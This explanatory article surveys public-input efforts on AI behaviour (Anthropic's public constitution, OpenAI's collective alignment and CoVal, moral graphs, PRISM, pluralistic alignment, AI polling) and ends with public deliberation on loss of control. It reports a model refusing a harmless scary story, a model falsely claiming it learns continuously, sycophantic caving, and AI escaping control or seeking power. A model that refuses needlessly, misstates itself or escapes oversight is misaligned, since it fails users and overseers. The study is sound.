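Moderation may have removed some disagreement before the scoring began. Moderators removed about three-quarters of the submitted statements. Many were duplicates or gibberish, and removing those wouldn't exaggerate agreement. But the moderators also rejected a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot of the time had no means of reporting anything. Whether software should inform on its users is a serious and probably divisive moral question. An AI agent that can send email could now do it, so the technical reason for excluding the question has mostly gone. Anthropic published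 examples of these decisions and accepted that reasonable people could disagree with them.

### Two constitutions and two models

The public constitution shared roughly half of its concepts with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) cited the limited overlap as a sign of how far Silicon Valley's views are from everyone else's.

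That reading goes too far, because an idea that appears on only one list may still be popular with the people who wrote the other. Anthropic's staff, for example, would be unlikely to object to a chatbot that disabled people can use. Participants also did not vote on Anthropic's whole constitution, since only seven of the 21 example statements drew on it. Some differences were real, though. Anthropic's constitution included a warning against appearing to give medical or legal advice. The organisers put a similar statement to the public, but nothing like it appears among the 75 principles.

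The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The clearest difference was on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, age and religion. Its answers to opinion surveys matched those of every American political group two to three points less closely than the other model's did, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

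Anthropic's version did slightly better on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which would mean winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference.

Individual conversations show how a model can apply a popular principle to cases its supporters may not have considered. One public principle favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model apologised and refused, while Anthropic's version wrote a ghost story. Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, even though participants had also voted for honesty. Anthropic's version replied, more accurately, that its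 knowledge was fixed after training.

The exercise had no way of settling such conflicts. Participants never ranked the principles, and the researchers gave them equal weight and left the trade-offs to the model. The public constitution tells a model to be "as law abiding as possible" and also to go along with questions "without filter". A user who asks how to pick a lock would bring these into conflict, and the votes don't show which one participants would have chosen. (Whether a model reliably follows its constitution at all is a separate matter, which this experiment did not measure directly.)

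### When people rank answers instead of rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about answers, which avoids some of the vagueness of principles. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Each participant considered between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution, which is a long public document about how its models should behave.

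OpenAI then gave the same answers to its GPT-5 Thinking model and told it to rank them according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

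This result compares people with a model's reading of a document, so it doesn't show that people agreed with each other to the same extent. If two participants each match the model on 80 out of 100 pairs of answers but disagree with it on different pairs, they will agree with each other on only 60.

The 80% may also overstate how well the Model Spec fits public opinion. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Where a rule was ambiguous, the model could have favoured the answer people tend to like, and this would have counted as agreement between the Model Spec and the public. OpenAI proposes repeating the comparison with other models, which would help, though most commercial models have had similar training.

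### Who decided what to change

OpenAI's researchers looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to the rankings. A reasoning model generated some proposals, and a researcher wrote others after reading participants' preferences. The researcher was slower but caught things the model missed, such as what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicide.

One of the adopted changes clarified the policy on political persuasion more than it changed it. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, explains that the old text already allowed general persuasive content that did not exploit anybody's particular characteristics. The new text, which appears in the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October, made clear that this meant content for a broad audience on any political topic, party or candidate.

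OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial changes that were popular with participants. Many wanted political content tailored to particular people, but the company refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a huge scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. The website LLMBase reports that OpenAI deferred this change. According to OwnYourAI, the company had no objection in principle but wanted more research and better safeguards first. The October edition still barred targeted political persuasion, and it barred erotica outside contexts such as science, history and art.

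An example in that edition shows why OpenAI hesitated over tailored political content. A 41-year-old father of two daughters tells the chatbot which candidate he is leaning towards and asks it to change his mind. The recommended reply gives him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but does not tailor the persuasion to him. If it did, anyone could get a tailored argument by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant who saw only this conversation might reasonably prefer the tailored reply, because the father asked for it. To see the danger, the participant would have to imagine the chatbot replying this way in millions of conversations.

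So OpenAI had a good reason to overrule its participants' support for erotica. They judged each case in isolation, without weighing erotica against children's safety, for example, or one principle against another. But the results OpenAI welcomed have the same weakness, which is a reason to be careful with the 80% figure too.

OpenAI made the final decisions. Its internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and practical constraints, and the researchers did not take the finished proposals back to participants. The company also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. Public input is one of several sources of feedback, and according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change and staff from several departments approve the final text.

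In the same article, OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. Colleagues at one company may have had less to disagree about than the public. But the public has not had the same opportunity, and it would be worth testing whether writing down the trade-offs precisely also helps a random sample of people agree.

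### The reasons behind the rankings

A ranking doesn't show why somebody prefers an answer. One person might like a reply because it is neutral and another because it is short, and they would disagree about the next reply. OpenAI had therefore also collected participants' reasons, which it released in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, from −10 for something the chatbot should avoid to 10 for something it should do, and could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

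The full version of CoVal keeps criteria that conflict, while a shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. In one invented prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants on average wanted the chatbot both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone. CoVal-core includes neither criterion. Its criteria are that the chatbot should warn the manager about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage advertisements aimed only at men.

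People seem to have agreed on much of what a good reply should contain but disagreed on whether it should condemn the person asking. A developer who looked only at CoVal-core would miss that disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They tested the criteria in a later round with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the study. Each person ranked three answers to a selection of 140 prompts. When two answers were compared, the one that better satisfied the criteria matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time, while guessing would match it 50% of the time. It matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Combining many rankings cancels out careless choices, which explains some of the difference. But it also cancels out real disagreement, so a method can predict the crowd's ranking fairly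 well and still be wrong about many of its members.

CoVal-core ordered about 90% of answer pairs the same way as the full version, which suggests that the criteria it leaves out don't matter much in practice. However, all three answers to each prompt were versions of one that the original crowd had ranked first. Answers that took opposite sides on a contested point would have been a harder test.

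Collecting reasons is a step towards deliberation, but participants in the original study did not see the criteria others wrote. Someone who wanted a moral objection never had to respond to someone who thought it would only make the manager stop listening. OpenAI could show people each other's reasons and ask them to rate the answers again. This would show whether they still disagree.

### Letting people vote on the finished rules

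Neither company asked participants to approve the final text. Andrew Konya and colleagues did seek participants' approval in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), one of ten projects OpenAI funded that year in a programme on democratic inputs to AI.

In a collective dialogue, participants answer open questions in their own words and vote on a selection of other people's answers. Software estimates how they would have voted on the rest. Konya and colleagues looked for answers with support across demographic groups and used GPT-4 to turn them into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then suggested revisions before a final vote. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000, far less than a citizens' assembly.

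The researchers ran the process three times with the American public, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the finished guidelines, with at least 70% support in every age, gender, religious, racial, education and political party group the researchers examined. This is stronger evidence of agreement than the popularity of separate statements, because people could see the clauses together. The topics were also more divisive than most of those in Anthropic's constitution.

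But a vote on a whole document can hide objections to parts of it. The guidelines also concerned how an assistant should talk about vaccines, not whether vaccination should be mandatory. People who disagree about mandates may still agree that a chatbot should give accurate information and suggest seeing a doctor, and that may be enough for a company that needs rules for a chatbot.

### Values instead of votes

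The philosopher's question of what people really care about is harder to answer with a vote, and another project in OpenAI's programme used interviews instead. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI model should respond to three deliberately divisive prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

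If a participant began with a slogan or a political position, the chatbot asked about the value behind it. It then summarised that value on a card, as a list of things to pay attention to in that situation. Someone who started with "abortion is wrong" might get a card about helping the girl consider her faith, and someone who started with "it's her choice" might get one about helping her think for herself.

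Participants next compared pairs of cards by reading a short story about a person who moves from one value to another and judging whether the person had become wiser. The researchers drew these judgements as arrows between cards, forming what they call a moral graph. Values that many arrows point to then guide the model in that kind of situation. The method can give more influence to people with relevant experience without anybody choosing the experts beforehand. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest.

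About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. This is encouraging because the prompts were chosen to divide people. However, participants agreed about a procedure and about how to advise someone, which does not settle whether abortion is moral.

The interviewer, a language model, also had a lot of influence because it asked the questions, wrote the cards and composed the stories that participants judged. Its gentle wording could have made values sound more compatible than they were. A person might accept a card about helping the girl consider her faith without noticing that it left out the original objection to abortion. The researchers could test for this by showing participants the answers a model gives under the winning values. Somebody who wanted the model to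 tell the girl that abortion is wrong might consider the process fair but still reject the model's advice.

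## Does agreement survive hard cases and cultural differences?

People agree less about specific cases than about principles, but some agreement survives. People around the world mostly want a self-driving car to save more lives, and Americans of both parties want the government to test AI systems that make important decisions. People agree much less on how to weigh one life against another, which AI answers are toxic or truthful, and who should set the rules.

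### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to their website saw a self-driving car that was about to crash and decided whether it should stay on course or swerve, knowing that somebody would die either way. The potential victims included pets as well as people. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people in each group, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

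Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. About 490,000 visitors also reported their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. These traits slightly affected how strong their preferences were, but did not reverse any of them.

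Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

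*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists country scores on a scale from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the country with the strongest. On sparing more people, the United States scored 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. On sparing the young, Mexico scored 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. Japan's zero means only that no other ranked country had a weaker preference, not that Japanese respondents were indifferent to the number of deaths.

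Differences in how strongly people hold their preferences still matter when two preferences conflict. Suppose a car must hit either one child or two pensioners. Two people could agree that it's better to save the young and better to save more lives, but still choose differently because they disagree about which matters more.

But these dilemmas are a poor guide to policy. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that visitors to the Moral Machine website had no way to say that a car should ignore age, sex and status. When they offered people that option, most chose it. This may partly explain why the Moral Machine results conflict with the position of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which in 2017 rejected any distinction by personal features such as age.

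In a real crash, it would also be uncertain who would die or whether the figure in the road was a child. Awad and colleagues accept this, and point out that harm is usually possible rather than certain, so designers have to decide how to share out risk. People who disagree about the child and the pensioners might easily agree that a car should slow down near a school. The visitors were also self-selected and did not discuss their choices, so the experiment can't show whether they would have reached a compromise.

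### What people want from a chatbot

Conversations with chatbots are closer to the decisions AI companies have to make every day. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first said what they wanted from an AI model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, mostly about their values or controversial topics, and scored the answers from 1 to 100.

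Most participants in the survey agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 for each quality. Aligning a model with values averaged only 54, with opinions spread widely on both sides.

Participants also disagreed about models' actual answers. If Americans saw an answer from the model most popular among them beside answers from three random rivals, only about 45% would prefer it. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. People with different religious views preferred different answers even when they asked the same question, "Does God exist?"

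Some of this had little to do with morality, since people also gave lower scores to models that refused to answer. The regional rankings are also uncertain, because PRISM covers few countries in most regions and includes only English speakers.

Averages can hide who loses from a choice. In one simulation, Kirk and colleagues let 100 randomly chosen white participants pick a model for everyone. The whole population was more satisfied on average than when a representative group of 100 chose, but people who weren't white were worse off.

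Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, returned to the PRISM participants' written instructions for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Participants wrote only a few sentences, so those who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. One participant asked a model about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded its accurate replies as propaganda. This person could sincerely support a principle of truthfulness and still object whenever a model followed it on this subject.

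Other requests conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, which limit what a model will say or do, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. Two people independently coded a sample of the instructions and agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. OpenAI's study found similar disputes over political and sexual content.

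### Whose ratings train the model?

When people disagree about an answer, a developer has to decide how to turn their ratings into training data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to gender-related questions on toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. On a typical quality, raters gave different scores to the same answer about 85% of the time, though this includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree".

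Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives found answers more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more so than white participants did. The researchers then trained separate models on each group's ratings. The model trained on women's ratings was about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than the one trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored almost five points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings.

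These effects are real but fairly small. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other a lot, so giving men and women separate chatbots would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with a model that had no extra training.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
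|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Used only the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that preserving disagreement worked 53% better than majority voting. But averaging did almost as well as preserving disagreement, so the table is weak evidence against averaging and stronger evidence against discarding opinions. Training only on unanimous answers did worst, perhaps partly because it left very little data.

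Another AI model scored the toxicity of the results, and its scores matched expert judgements 85% of the time. But the scores reflect a single standard of toxicity, and the raters had disagreed about what that standard should be. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method would satisfy the most people, or whether any method would satisfy the minority.

### What unites and divides countries

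The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, now runs a regular international survey called Global Dialogues. Participants answer questions and vote on each other's responses. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in seven rounds during 2025.

They broadly agreed on one subject, with 87% fearing that children would become emotionally dependent on AI. Fewer, 73%, supported actively discouraging such attachments, so some people who had this fear did not support that response.

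Regions differed most over AI's effect on personal relationships, where agreement was 88% among Central American participants but only 13% among Central Asian ones, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. But each round had only about 1,000 participants, so there may have been very few from either region. Eight people from each would be enough to produce these percentages, after rounding, if one agreed in Central Asia and seven agreed in Central America.

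A larger survey also found a cultural divide on this subject, this time between Asian and Western respondents. YouGov asked nearly 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong about sex and romance involving AI. The Asian respondents seemed more accepting, according to Watchmen Daily Journal's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026).

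People can also agree on a policy but disagree about the reasons for it. In the eighth Global Dialogue, with 1,041 people in 64 countries, 52% preferred a future of guaranteed jobs and 39% a future of guaranteed income. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* found that supporters of guaranteed jobs often mentioned purpose and social connection, but some argued that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence". 10% of Buddhist participants agreed with that argument, compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia. A majority of 52% is too small to call a consensus, even an overlapping consensus, which allows people to agree for different reasons.

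In the same survey, a preference that held in every region and income group reversed when the question changed. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global fund should deliver the benefits of AI, 67% chose cash and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The organisers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, which seems plausible since 56% distrusted their own government.

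These participants came from an online panel, and two-thirds were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project describes Global Dialogues as a structured conversation, not a representative poll of each country. Elsewhere, it concludes that cultural differences prove universal AI governance "will fail". That conclusion is too strong for such data and hard to reconcile with the near-unanimous worry about children.

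### Why Republicans and Democrats agree on regulation

In the United States, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favour regulating AI. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults, who read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before answering. Experts from both sides had checked the material. The table gives results from the program's report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

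| Proposal | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests before companies can use AI for decisions that affect people's lives | 84% | 81% |
| Government audits of such systems already in use | 82% | 78% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 81% |
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% |

Most respondents also found the arguments against testing convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation, but still chose regulation. This makes the result more reliable than one from a poll that mentions only benefits. The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll also found cross-party support, but gave respondents much less to consider.

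These results are compatible with the disagreements over AI answers because the survey asked about support for a general test, whereas Ali and colleagues asked people to judge individual answers. The proposed government test would check whether an AI system makes biased decisions. A Republican and a Democrat could both support it and then disagree about a hiring system that favours applicants from underrepresented groups, which one might consider a remedy for bias and the other an example of it.

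Party differences also become clearer when a question involves a trade-off or a priority. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that Californians of both parties wanted companies to test their most advanced systems. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put safety ahead of innovation, and 79% of Democrats supported policies to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, compared with 58% of Republicans.

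Such general agreement, like agreement on the ideas behind the US Food and Drug Administration, could be enough to create a testing agency. But voters who wanted the agency might not like its decisions on disputed cases.

### Can AI systems accommodate disagreement?

Some researchers think that AI developers should stop looking for one answer that suits everybody. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three kinds of model that could represent different values:

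- **An Overton pluralistic model** presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
- **A steerable model** adopts a particular perspective when somebody asks it to, such as a religious tradition or a school of philosophy.
- **A distributional model** gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

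A distributional model is useful for predicting survey results but is a strange source of advice. If 5% of the population held a cruel opinion, it would appear in about 5% of the model's answers. Developers would also have to choose which population to represent. For a chatbot with users everywhere, that choice is a version of the original problem.

Steerable models allow different defaults for different people. This suits many PRISM participants, who wrote instructions such as never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". One user could have a warm, chatty assistant and another a cold one without either having to persuade the other.

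Defaults for whole communities are harder to justify, because communities contain dissenters. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested language models on conflicts between a person's own preference and a local custom. The models' answers favoured the individual in 0.8% to 34.2% of cases, depending on the model family. A woman who asks how to decline a family custom might therefore be advised to follow it, because a developer tried to respect her culture. Letting her change the default would help, but some relatives might object to that too. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering a model towards a group can stereotype the group's members, and that developers would still have to refuse some perspectives, such as those that promote hatred.

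Presenting several views works well when a user wants to think through a question such as abortion, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train even a single small model to do this. But somebody must decide which views are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model creates a false balance between, say, vaccine researchers and people who think vaccines contain microchips, and if it is too narrow, people whose views are excluded will call it censorship.

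*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that variety is not enough if a model abandons its view as soon as the user objects. It argues that a model should keep real conflicts of value visible and make clear whether it changed its position for a good reason or merely to please. This would improve conversations, but it offers less help when an AI has to act. An agent that discovers its user committing fraud can describe three views on whether to tell the police, but it still has to decide whether to tell them.

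### Shared limits, with freedom inside them

A compromise is to agree on a few limits and let people choose for themselves within them, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for setting a non-negotiable minimum standard first, and accepts that this would exclude "a vast array of actual human preferences". Such exclusion is reasonable for a rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon, because the freedom to build one would endanger everyone else's freedom.

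However, people disagree about where to set many of the limits. Some PRISM participants called guardrails censorship, while others considered the same limits basic safety. A shorter list of limits would be easier to agree on but would settle fewer disputes.

Even a limit that everyone accepts can be hard to apply. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a security expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. The same code might help a criminal, so a ban on assisting hackers doesn't settle what the model should do. The researchers wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and gave them to four models. The models recognised the difficulty and dealt with it suitably in only 13.7% of responses, for example by asking whether the user had authorisation. The test was small and artificial,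 but it suggests that models can't yet fill the gaps in a short list of limits.

### Decisions that bind everyone

Pluralism fails most clearly when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether to build a system at all. Two neighbours can choose chatbots with different personalities, but they cannot choose separately whether to live in a world where a company has built superintelligence. If the company builds it, the neighbour who considered the risk unacceptable bears that risk anyway. If a government forbids it, the other loses whatever benefits the system would have brought, perhaps including a cure for a disease he has.

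Different rules for different countries don't solve this either, because a country that bans a dangerous system is still exposed to one built abroad. People can bargain over the speed of development, or over what a company must prove before it proceeds, but the result applies to everyone, so they need a procedure that the losers will accept.

People agree to some extent on what the procedure should protect. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that about eight in ten participants wanted AI agents to ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this made them slower. But a user's permission can't replace the permission of everyone a new system might harm.

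People also trust different institutions to decide. In the same Global Dialogue, participants in Asia had relatively high trust in AI companies and less in governments, while in Europe the reverse was true. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country or the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. This makes a global decision harder, because the companies building the most capable systems are mostly American or Chinese. The treaty on autonomous weapons is a more hopeful example, because the proposal that three-quarters of Republicans and Democrats supported included an international agency to enforce the ban.

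## Do public deliberations take up existential risk and the control problem?

Public deliberations rarely take up existential risk or the control problem, and almost never as their main subject. Participants in deliberations on AI often ask for humans to stay in control of it, but organisers seldom ask them to discuss how AI could escape control or what would prevent this. As of December 2026, no citizens' assembly with randomly selected members appears to have been about superintelligence or human extinction.

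### Existential risk in the ethics guidelines

Ethics guidelines left out the subject before public deliberations did. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major guidelines and reported that none of them discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can do). Hagendorff suggested that this was because the people who wrote them were mostly computer scientists rather than philosophers. In his view, people without technical experience of AI, such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, were more likely than experts to fear superintelligence. This explanation is less convincing now, because two of the most prominent people warning about extinction, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are computer scientists who helped to invent modern AI.

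The finding is slightly too strong, because the sample included the Asilomar principles, one of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". But one exception among 21 documents doesn't change the general picture, and neither does the larger review by Corrêa and colleagues. None of the 17 recurring principles in that review is specifically about extinction or loss of control, though authors could have raised either under a broader heading such as safety.

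Human control was a much more common theme. The version Hagendorff published in 2020 covers 22 guidelines, and 54% of them included human oversight, control or auditing, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). But this theme includes routine audits of ordinary software, which have little to do with the control problem. Hagendorff also noticed that the most popular principles, such as privacy and fairness, were the ones engineers already had technical fixes for. Loss of control had no such fix, which may be another reason so few authors wrote about it.

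### The Swiss citizens' assembly

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend, and the organisers chose the 40 from among them by weighted lottery.

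The participants chose the issues themselves. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, first explained the history of AI, how it works, and the data, energy and computing power it needs. Two members of parliament joined a discussion of digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. After further talks, the participants sorted their concerns into eight clusters, then narrowed these to five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI output, and responsible use.

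The participants' 20 proposals are mostly practical. They include a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label to certify that a human made something, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. None concerns an AI system that people can't control. The call for control is in the preamble, which the organisers based on participants' closing remarks. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", the participants opposed letting AI make decisions in their place and called for limits on its capacity to decide autonomously.

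This worry was already common in the survey beforehand, in which 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. More were that concerned about hacking and other malicious uses (81%), deepfakes and disinformation (77%) and privacy (65%), and fewer about job losses (59%) and biased decisions (50%). Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and the published figures imply that about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, compared with 68% for data protection. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so concern in the whole population may be higher or lower.

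The format may explain why such a common worry produced no proposal. Participants had to address their proposals to Swiss society or Swiss policymakers, and Switzerland can create a label but can't decide what an American company builds. The organisers also don't list loss of control among the topics of the talks. By contrast, Salathé's talk covered Swiss AI initiatives, and the participants later asked for lasting funding for AI research, citing his own university as one example. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently didn't feel steered. But people tend to make proposals about what they have just learned, and these participants had learned little about the control problem.

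### The People's Panel on AI

Britain's People's Panel on AI was smaller, with 11 randomly selected members. The campaign group Connected by Data convened it in the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023. The panel learned about AI mainly from the AI Fringe, a separate programme of events in London. The Fringe's organisers wanted to include historically underrepresented communities and to expand the discussion beyond the summit's focus on the safety of the most capable models, known as frontier AI. This gave the panel a broader view of AI but left less time for the risks that governments discussed at the summit.

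The panel asked for a global governing body for AI that would include citizens, affected groups and independent academics as well as governments, companies and civil society. It also wanted citizens to be central to AI governance in Britain. Responding to existential risk would probably require a global body, but the panel didn't specifically give that task to the one it proposed. It also didn't say what powers the body would have, such as whether it could inspect companies' laboratories or stop them from training models.

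### How Americans ranked the risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) is the best evidence of how much the public cares about loss of control relative to other risks. In June 2023 the organisation asked 1,000 Americans, who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, what they most wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe. Participants saw two statements at a time, picked the one they preferred, and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements that remained after moderation, but the five most popular all came from participants. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. This was a ranking exercise more than a deliberation, although six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI.

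The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores. Oversight, which included whether people can control and monitor AI systems, scored highest, followed by understanding and governance. "Advanced AI", which covered AI systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth.

Advanced AI ranked sixth of the 15 categories overall. Four of the 15, including the top three, concerned how to manage AI. Among the 11 categories of risk, advanced AI came third, behind misuse and unreliable performance and ahead of discrimination and effects on jobs and the economy. The scores are relative, so they don't show how worried anybody was. People also disliked some strong wording, and a statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" came third from last.

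The organisers set out to identify risks that AI developers could test for. Their appendix suggests tests for power-seeking and "existentially risky behavior", but none of their six recommendations mentions these. They recommended, among other things, monitoring AI systems after release, enforcing rules against misuse, and testing whether people rely on AI too much. The moderators also removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they couldn't act on it. This is understandable in a project with an AI company as its audience, but one of the main disagreements between AI companies and people who fear extinction is whether to build a technology at all.

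In the discussion with OpenAI, participants described a different way people could lose control. One expected AI to become better than people at every decision. Governments and others would then rely on it, which "will make us lose control over our life". The participant added that this might be an improvement but was still frightening. Another, who used ChatGPT every day, felt that she was already becoming dependent on it. In this scenario, people hand over one decision at a time, each for a good reason, without any machine having to rebel. This is a version of the control problem, although the participants did not use the term. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation.

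### Volunteers who discussed the control problem

One group discussed the control problem at length, but its members were volunteers from a campaigning organisation. In late October 2025, Project Save the World began a five-week inquiry into the risks of AI. Members registered and promised to study before each weekly meeting, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

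Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* records that the inquiry's members considered whether developers know enough to keep AI under human control. They adopted computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that AI should keep deferring to human preferences and learn them over time, rather than have fixed goals, and should avoid irreversible actions that would take away people's future choices. The members would ideally have paused AI development until designers could build this in, but considered a pause unrealistic because people already use AI in so many important projects. They also wanted a global citizens' assembly on AI with randomly selected members.

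The group issued its recommendations "by consensus", though one recommendation records a disagreement. Some members wanted companies to publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model independently, because this would spread power. Others thought publishing the weights would make it too easy to do things like manipulate dangerous viruses.

People who join an organisation with this name are probably more concerned about global threats than most people, so the inquiry is weak evidence of what a random sample would conclude. It does suggest that a few weeks are enough to discuss the subject seriously.

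The table compares these four exercises with Meta's forum on chatbots.

| Exercise | Was loss of control on the agenda? | Did participants raise it? | Did a recommendation follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
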